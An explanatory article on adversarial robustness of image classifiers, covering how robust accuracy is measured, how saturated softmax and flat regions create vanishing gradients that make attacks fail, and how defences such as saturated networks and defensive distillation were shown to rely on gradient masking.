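# Vanishing Gradients and the Overestimation of Adversarial Robustness

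## What does robust accuracy measure, and which way does a failed attack push it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs to cause an error. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever small change an attacker makes. Checking every small change is infeasible for most neural networks, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a change that causes an error, and count the images on which it finds none.

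When an attack finds no change to the input that causes a misclassification, either no such change exists or the attack missed it. Most attacks follow gradients, so where the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, they can miss many such changes and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

To a classifier, an image is a list $x$ of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns that list into one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

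$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows as $p_y$ falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. To do this, the attack uses the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter.

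The margin is a more direct quantity. It is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the model classifies the input correctly and negative when it doesn't.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally sets out three conditions for an adversarial example: the classifier assigns it a wrong class, it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ (the perturbation radius) of an image that the classifier gets right, and it is a valid input, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Distance is most often measured with the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The $\epsilon$-ball around an image is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. A typical radius for small colour photographs is 8/255,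 or eight brightness levels out of 255. A radius of 0.5 would make the test meaningless, because an attacker could turn any image into a solid grey square.

Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

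The radius and the norm are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read some form of output. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but not vice versa.

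### Two gradient attacks

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full allowance $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The reason for using the sign of the gradient is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to change every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The score then moves by $\epsilon$ times the number of pixels times the average magnitude of the weights. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 0.1, the score moves by about 78 times that average, even though no pixel changes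 by more than 0.1.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a radius of 0.25. A deep network is only roughly linear near a given image, so FGSM's single step may miss the worst perturbation.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size $\alpha$, the rule is

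$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has strayed outside the $\epsilon$-ball or the valid range back to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually begins at a random point in the ball rather than at the image itself, and evaluators repeat it from several starting points, because the gradient at the original image can be a bad guide to what lies a short distance away.

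Under the maximum norm, both attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry. A pixel whose entry is $10^{-12}$ therefore moves as far as one whose entry is 10, so a small gradient does not by itself stop either attack. A pixel does not move if its entry is exactly zero, and it moves a full step in the wrong direction if its entry has the wrong sign.

A network can still have adversarial examples that PGD fails to find. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. This is decent evidence about the networks they studied, but they conceded that it does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and an attacker needs only one such point within the ball.

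### Three kinds of robust accuracy

*True robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. *Measured robust accuracy*, or empirical robust accuracy, is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack. *Certified robust accuracy* is the share for which a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole $\epsilon$-ball at once, has proved that the model classifies the input correctly under every allowed perturbation.

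For one model, one set of test inputs and one threat model, the three always stand in the same order:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{measured}.$$

An input is truly robust if the smallest margin anywhere in its ball is positive. An attack evaluates some points in the ball and reports the lowest margin it finds, which cannot be below the true minimum. If that margin is negative, the attack has found a perturbation that works, so the input is not robust. If it is positive, a point the attack never tried may still have a negative margin. A verifier instead computes a provable lower bound on the margin across the whole ball. A positive bound proves that the input is robust, but a negative one may only mean that the verifier's approximation was too crude. So every certified input is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives the attack.

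Measured robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on FGSM examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its robust accuracy against FGSM was therefore 82.1%, but FGSM takes only one step, so this result doesn't show how the network would do against an attack that takes more. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, noting that its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

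This ordering can also reveal errors. If accuracy under attack were lower than certified accuracy, either the proof or the attack would contain a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, and the AutoAttack figure is higher at every radius.

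The term "empirical robust accuracy" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. It usually means accuracy against a fixed set of attacks, as in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), and this gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) use the term for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is a lower bound.

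### The same relation for distances

Some evaluations don't fix a radius but look for the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a given input. An attack gives an upper bound on this distortion. If it finds a working perturbation of size 0.13, the smallest one is 0.13 or less. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below some size works. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that if a verifier can decide whether a working perturbation exists within any given radius, it can also find the minimum distortion by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

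A security guarantee needs a true lower bound, and as Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, "An estimate of a bound is not a bound." The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound from gradients at randomly sampled points. Where those gradients are zero, the model appears nearly constant, so it scores as very robust whether or not it is.

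### Ten invented inputs

Suppose a test set has ten images and the agreed radius is 0.1. The second column of this made-up table gives the true minimum distortion, which an evaluator would not normally know.

| Image | True minimum distortion | Smallest perturbation the attack found | Radius the verifier proved safe | Counts as robust at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | in no figure |
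| B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | in no figure |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | in no figure |
| D | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | measured only |
| E | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.05 | measured only |
| F | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | measured and true |
| G | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | all three |
| H | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 | measured and true |
| I | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 | all three |
| J | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 | all three |

Five images, F to J, are robust, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. The attack also fails on D and E, although both have a damaging perturbation within the radius, so the measured robust accuracy is 70%. The verifier proves only G, I and J safe, so the certified robust accuracy is 30%. The average distortion is also lowest for the verifier (0.077) and highest for the attack (0.164), with the true value between them at 0.118.

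A second attack that breaks only image D would give a measured figure of 90% on its own, or 80% if image A, which the model already misclassifies, is counted as an error. Combining the two attacks, so that an image counts as broken if either one succeeds, lowers the measured figure from 70% to 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image in this way because an attacker needs only one method to work on each input. More attacks can lower the measured figure towards 50%, but no valid attack can push it below that. A complete verifier, which settles every input if given enough time, would raise the certified figure to 50%.

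### The direction of the error

A failed attack makes robust accuracy look too high, never too low, so it understates adversarial error, which is one minus robust accuracy. In the example, the attack gives an adversarial error of 30%, but the true value is 50%.

The direction of the bias can be confusing because some papers report robust accuracy and others report adversarial risk, which is the expected loss under attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the risk measured with an attack is "biased downwards" from the true adversarial risk. Underestimating risk means overestimating robustness. They contrast this with ordinary test error, which is unbiased. It may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set reduces the discrepancy. A larger test set doesn't correct the bias from a weak attack,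 because the attack will keep missing the same kinds of perturbation.

Published robust accuracies tend to be too high, as expected if some of the attacks used to measure them failed. Croce and Hein ran their own attacks on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

### How a reported figure can come out too low

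Reported figures are sometimes too low because of counting mistakes. The most obvious mistake is accepting perturbations from outside the allowed set. An attack that uses a larger radius than stated, or that pushes a white pixel from 1.0 to 1.1, produces errors that the threat model excludes, and counting them wrongly lowers the score. Changing the norm has a similar effect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Breaking that model with another kind of perturbation may be well worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

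Repeated testing can make a randomised model look less robust than it is. Some defences "purify" an image before classifying it by adding random noise and then removing it with a generative model, so the same input can get different answers on different runs. If the model classifies an input correctly with probability $p$ on each run, it is right on all $N$ runs with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.95$ and $N = 50$, that is under 8%. An evaluator who counts an input as broken after one wrong answer in fifty will report that the model is very fragile, even though it usually answers correctly. Repeated attacks on a deterministic model don't have this problem, because a perturbation that works once works every time.

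Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that stopping at the defence's first random failure can overstate an attack's success. They reran DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification, and retested its saved adversarial images. The defence's accuracy, averaged over fifty purification runs per image, was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original evaluation. The comparison is rough because accuracy on unperturbed images also differed, at 93.33% against 87.50%. The original figure apparently understated the defence's accuracy against DiffAttack but still overstated its robustness, since the paper's own attack, which computes exact gradients through the whole purification process, reduced accuracy to 42.75%.

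Whether one failure in many runs should count depends on the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that an attacker who can easily resubmit the same input needs only one run to succeed, so $p^N$ is the right measure against that attacker. In their experiments, the robust accuracy of a classifier that votes over noisy copies of an image fell as the number of permitted attempts rose, while that of a version with fixed noise held steady.

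An attack on a randomised model can also inflate robust accuracy if it accepts a perturbation after a single misclassification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's version for randomised models does this, so it can select a perturbation that fooled the model by chance and that the model classifies correctly the next time. The reported accuracy was higher than under plain PGD with averaged gradients, and the gap largely disappeared once the selection used twenty evaluations per candidate.

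The remaining mistake is to quote a certified figure as the true robust accuracy. Maleki and Adibi give an example with a small network for handwritten digits. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower, generally tighter one certified 22%. Running the slower verifier on the inputs the fast one had left undecided raised the total to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. Quoting 14% as the network's robust accuracy would therefore have understated it by at least 22 percentage points.

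## How does a trained network come to give an attack a zero gradient?

An attack computes the input gradient with the chain rule, which splits it into two factors. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, write it as

$$\nabla_x L = \psi J, \qquad \psi = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

The error signal $\psi$ has one entry per class, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that class's logit. The Jacobian $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel. The gradient is the product of the two, so it vanishes if either one vanishes.

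The error signal is zero in a *saturated loss*, where the logits still vary with the image but the loss is so close to zero that its computed gradient is useless. If the Jacobian is zero, the image is in a *flat region*, where changing the pixels doesn't change the logits, at least for small changes. Choosing a different loss changes only the error signal, so it can fix a saturated loss but not a flat region.

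### A saturated loss in 32-bit arithmetic

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. The error signal is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The entries of the error signal add up to zero.

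With two classes, only the margin matters. Let $m = z_y - z_o$, where $z_o$ is the other class's logit. The other class then has probability $p_o = e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which is very nearly $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. The error signal is $-p_o$ for the correct class and $+p_o$ for the other, so

$$\nabla_x L = p_o\,(\nabla_x z_o - \nabla_x z_y) = -p_o \nabla_x m.$$

In exact arithmetic, this gradient points in the direction that shrinks the margin, however large the margin is. The factor $p_o$ affects only the gradient's length.

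Computers round numbers, and the usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. It can store $10^{-30}$, but it rounds $1 + 10^{-30}$ to 1. The gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number is $2^{-23}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Once $e^{-m}$ falls below half that gap, at a margin of about 16.6, $1 + e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then 1, and its entry in the error signal, $p_y - 1$, is exactly 0.

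The other class's entry stays nonzero up to a much larger margin, because it is computed directly as a small number rather than as the difference between two numbers near 1. At a margin of about 87, it drops below the smallest number the format stores at full precision. Some hardware replaces anything smaller with zero, while other hardware keeps such numbers with fewer digits, so the entry doesn't become zero until the margin reaches about 103.

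| Margin | Exact size of both entries | Computed entry for the correct class | Computed entry for the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $-6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 15 | $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $-3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 17 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 50 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |
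| 90 | $8.2 \times 10^{-40}$ | 0 | $8.2 \times 10^{-40}$ or 0 |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

For margins from about 17 to somewhere between 87 and 103, the computed gradient is wrong but not zero. It is $p_o \nabla_x z_o$, which lacks the term that would lower the correct class's logit. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the other logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3. Brightening the pixel widens the margin, so the attack should darken it. The exact gradient entry, $p_o(1 - 3)$, is negative, but the computed entry, $p_o \times 1$, is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel by a full step. The damage depends on the network, because the lost term would not have changed the sign if brightening had raised one logit and lowered the other.

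This middle range is easy to miss in a written formula. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, write the gradient as a sum of differences $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$, each multiplied by a probability. In that form, even a tiny probability multiplies the right difference. But software that subtracts the label from the probabilities before backpropagating loses the correct class's term in the subtraction.

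FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they can still perturb an image along entries as small as $10^{-22}$, but not along entries that are exactly zero. If every entry is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy is about the same as the accuracy on unperturbed images.

More precise arithmetic only raises the margin at which the whole gradient underflows to zero. Yu and Xu put this margin at 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit. The 16-bit figure matches the point at which $1 + e^{-m}$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic because both depend on the number $2^{-24}$. Yu and Xu also ran PGD at all three precisions with the margin held at chosen values. The attack behaved similarly at each precision but collapsed at a different margin.

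Ordinary training can push margins this high. For a correctly classified image the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, point out that large weights alone can produce large margins, since multiplying a weight matrix by a constant multiplies the differences between its outputs by the same constant. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, without weight decay, which penalises large weights. Many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$. Correcting the attack for near-zero loss lowered the network's accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points, compared with 4.48 points for a version trained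 with weight decay. Networks not intended as defences, including classifiers that read marks on paper ballots, can therefore saturate the loss too.

### Flat regions

Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with a negative input is inactive. Its output stays at zero when its input changes slightly, so it passes no gradient back. If every path from the pixels to the logits runs through an inactive unit, the Jacobian is zero.

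A network with one pixel, $x$, shows the effect. The correct class's logit is always 1, and the other class's logit is $30\max(0, x - 0.55)$. At $x = 0.5$ the ReLU is inactive and the margin is 1. The loss is 0.31, far from saturated, yet its gradient is exactly zero. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.6, where the other logit is 1.5 and the network misclassifies the image. PGD started at the original image misses this attack because the zero gradient keeps it from moving.

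Changing the loss doesn't help in this example, because any loss that depends on the image only through the logits is constant wherever the logits are constant. A random starting point can help, because one start in four lands above 0.55, where the unit is active and the gradient leads to the adversarial example. Random starts help much less when the loss is saturated throughout the ball.

In ordinary networks, inactive ReLUs usually distort the gradient without removing it. When FGSM perturbed images by 8/255 in Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, 7.73% of the ReLUs switched on or off. In the max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small group, 20.60% of the units switched to a different value. The attack had therefore used the gradient of a slightly different network from the one that processed the perturbed image. Smoothing these functions while computing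 the gradient typically lowered accuracy under attack by about one percentage point. The largest drop, from 49.74% to 39.69%, occurred when FGSM attacked a deeper network trained on photographs of house numbers.

A sigmoid unit outputs $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, which levels off at 0 and 1. Its slope is $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $h = 20$. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $\sigma(20)$ rounds to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. The same rounding affects the softmax, but here it happens inside the network, before the logits. As a result, the computed logits may not vary with the pixels at all, even though the exact logits still vary a little. Again, changing the loss can't restore the gradient, but an attacker can compute one from a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids.

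Step functions are flat between jumps, even in exact arithmetic. Quantised networks, which store numbers at low precision to save memory and computation, often round the outputs of their units to a fixed set of levels. The rounding function has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where its slope is undefined. *David and Goliath* (2024), which evaluates attacks on quantised networks for small devices, describes how rounding can erase a small perturbation and leave the output unchanged, so an attack that estimates gradients from outputs gets zero. A slightly larger perturbation may cross a jump, which can make the estimate very large. These networks still had adversarial examples. Perturbations transferred from another model reduced the accuracy of one 8-bit network to 29.90%.

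### The saturated networks of 2017

In March 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli proposed a defence meant to produce saturation deliberately, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). The idea came from dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives its inputs. Parts of a dendrite respond like switches and spend much of their time far below or far above their threshold. They reasoned that small disturbances would have trouble passing through a system built from such parts.

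They imitated this by adding a penalty to the training loss that pushed each unit's input towards the flat part of its activation function. For a ReLU the penalty was the unit's output, and for a sigmoid it was the slope. They gradually raised the penalty's weight during training. They then tested the networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the FGSM attack with a radius of 0.25.

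The saturated networks kept 94.43% accuracy under attack with sigmoids, 94.59% with ReLUs and 98.45% in a convolutional version. The same architectures trained normally kept 0%, 0.41% and 5.62%. The saturated networks also beat adversarially trained ones, although they had not been trained on adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to stronger, iterative attacks. They attributed the protection partly to a very flat mapping, in which a large change to an image's pixels barely changed the output probabilities. But a saturated softmax also keeps the probabilities nearly constant, even when the logits change.

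Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in April with *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the apparent robustness. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the normally trained one, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the few remaining images.

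*Vanishing Gradients and the Overestimation of Adversarial Robustness* attacks the sigmoid network by reducing the gain of its sigmoids, which makes each curve less steep. It computes the gradient on this modified copy, builds the perturbed image in the usual way and gives the image to the original network. The ReLU network had a saturated softmax, so the paper scales down the outputs of the last layer instead. The table gives the accuracy of each network.

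| Network | Unperturbed images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, normal training | 98% | 2.5% | not run |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, normal training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not run |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The same penalty produced a region that was flat, as computed, in the sigmoid network and a saturated loss in the ReLU network. Repairing the sigmoid network therefore required changing the inside of the network, while the ReLU network needed only smaller logits.

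Attacks using gradients from copies of the network with a gain below $10^{-3}$ fooled the original network most of the time. As the gain rose towards its original value, some gradient entries became exactly zero, and the attack's success rate fell along with the share of non-zero entries.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the reported robustness came from anything more than a numerical limitation. That seems fair, and Brendel and Bethge's own networks had almost no robustness to a single FGSM step once the gradient was usable.

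### Dividing the logits by a constant

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions, because the largest logit is still the largest for every image. The set of adversarial examples therefore stays the same, and so does the true robust accuracy.

Multiplying the logits by a constant $\alpha > 1$ changes the cross-entropy gradient but not the network's predictions. The margin grows from $m$ to $\alpha m$, and the probability of the other class falls from about $e^{-m}$ to about $e^{-\alpha m}$. PGD has a usable gradient at a margin of 5, but multiplying the logits by 30 raises the margin to 150, where the 32-bit gradient is exactly zero. One extra line of code could therefore raise a network's measured robust accuracy almost to its accuracy on unperturbed images.

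In 2020 Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. After each division, they attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031. They recorded the robust accuracy and, for the correctly classified images, the share of gradient entries equal to zero. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

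On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 78.94%. The result was the same for three step sizes, the largest twenty times the smallest, with and without momentum. One would expect this if nearly all the gradients were zero, because a zero gradient produces no step, whatever the step size. When PGD used the margin as its loss, which avoids the softmax, accuracy fell to between 40% and 42%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the misleading 78.94% came from the choice of attack, not from their paper.

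Yu and Xu later plotted this model's margins, which ran from roughly 5,000 to 25,000. Margins that large would give a zero gradient even in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing them by 10 would leave margins of at least 500, far above the 32-bit limit of about 103. Dividing by 100 would bring some of them under that limit, and dividing by 1,000 would leave a range of about 5 to 25, where the gradient is no longer zero and is accurate for many images.

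In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found 79.12% accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy PGD. When they kept the same loss and only divided each image's logits by the gap between the two largest, accuracy fell to 40.15%, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack.

An error of this size is unusual among the tested models. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy only from 55.21% to 53.27%. Yu and Xu had found no margins above 10 in a TRADES model, so underflow cannot explain this drop. They attribute it to ordinary rounding error. Rescaling may also lower accuracy because it changes how much weight the gradient gives each wrong class, which affects the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic.

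Shrinking the logits can also weaken an attack. As they shrink, the probabilities approach equality, and the gradient pulls the image towards every wrong class at once instead of favouring the closest one. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 0.1, its accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 61.27%.

Rescaling can also help identify why an attack failed. It multiplies the Jacobian by a constant, so a zero Jacobian stays zero. If rescaling alone makes an attack work, the loss must have been saturated. Gupta and Ajanthan applied it to binary networks, whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$. One such network kept 47.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and 38.49% with twenty random restarts, while the full-precision version kept 0.04%. With a suitable scale for the logits, PGD reduced the binary network's accuracy to zero. Since PGD uses only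 the signs of the gradient's entries, they inferred that rescaling had made some entries non-zero that had been exactly zero.

The same pattern appears in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025). Xuan, Yang and Li trained networks with the logits divided by a constant, called the temperature, and removed the division before attacking them. A network trained at temperature 100 needs logits 100 times larger to reach the same training loss, so removing the division leaves very large margins.

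Xuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD when trained at temperature 1, and 0.56% at temperature 10. Accuracy rose to 91.09% at temperature 30 and 94.29% at temperature 100, compared with 95.05% on unperturbed images. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 37.32% at temperature 100. They concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class.

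They attribute the resistance to PGD to the geometry of the trained network, in which an image lies about equally far from all the wrong classes and the attack has no clear direction. They also argue that the correct class contributes little to the gradient when the network is confident. But the entries of the error signal sum to zero, so in exact arithmetic the correct class contributes as much as all the other classes combined, and its contribution is lost only through rounding. The sudden jump between temperatures 10 and 30 also looks more like a numerical threshold than a gradual gain in robustness. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before running PGD would test the rounding explanation directly.

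## Which defences looked robust only because attacks could not use their gradients?

Many published defences lost most of their measured robustness when attackers repaired the defences' own gradients or attacked without them. Some of these defences contain a component with no useful gradient. In others, the training method unintentionally caused the problem.

### Defensive distillation

Xuan and colleagues' networks, which resisted PGD after training at a high temperature, closely resemble an older defence called defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ of up to 100 before the softmax. Its probabilities then replace the labels on the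 training images, so a badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one". The second network learns from these soft labels at the same temperature. After training, the temperature goes back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to give a smoother model, whose outputs change less when the pixels change. They tested the distilled models with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount to reach a chosen wrong class. With up to 112 pixels to change, JSMA succeeded 95.89% of the time on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% on one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

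The gradients did shrink at $T = 100$, where 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient size below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 in the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of low sensitivity. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, in which a saturated softmax would also produce gradients this small.

Their argument for smoothness leaves out the growth of the logits during training at a high temperature. If the logits stay the same, dividing them by $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They reasoned that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. However, the weights also preserve the very large logits that this training produces, as in Xuan and colleagues' networks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of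 an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two small changes to how JSMA chooses pixels. The modified attack caused 96.4% of MNIST images to be misclassified as the chosen class at $T = 100$, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they note the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

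One version of JSMA also fails on distilled networks, even though it uses the logits directly and so avoids softmax saturation. It fails because it gives every change in a logit equal weight. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but raises the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted by 15, the attack doesn't change that pixel. Larger logits make this flaw more damaging.

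A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks with a loss based on the logits, one for each of three distance metrics. All three had a 100% success rate on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made JSMA fail increasingly often but did not visibly change the size of the perturbations the new Euclidean-distance attack needed.

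Distillation did have a small effect, raising the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is larger than Carlini and Wagner's verdict of "almost no value" suggests. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about three levels out of 255.

In the same month as the first break, the defence's inventors reported that distillation also defended against FGSM. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) found that it cut FGSM's success rate on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 from 88.03% to under 1.5%. This does not make the defence robust, because other attacks still find adversarial examples. But Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM continued to fail even with the logits divided by $T$, and they could not explain why.

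*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. Such a model can still have adversarial examples. An attacker can train a substitute network to imitate the model's answers, attack the substitute using its gradients, and submit the resulting images to the original model. On MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every temperature when it used a substitute's.

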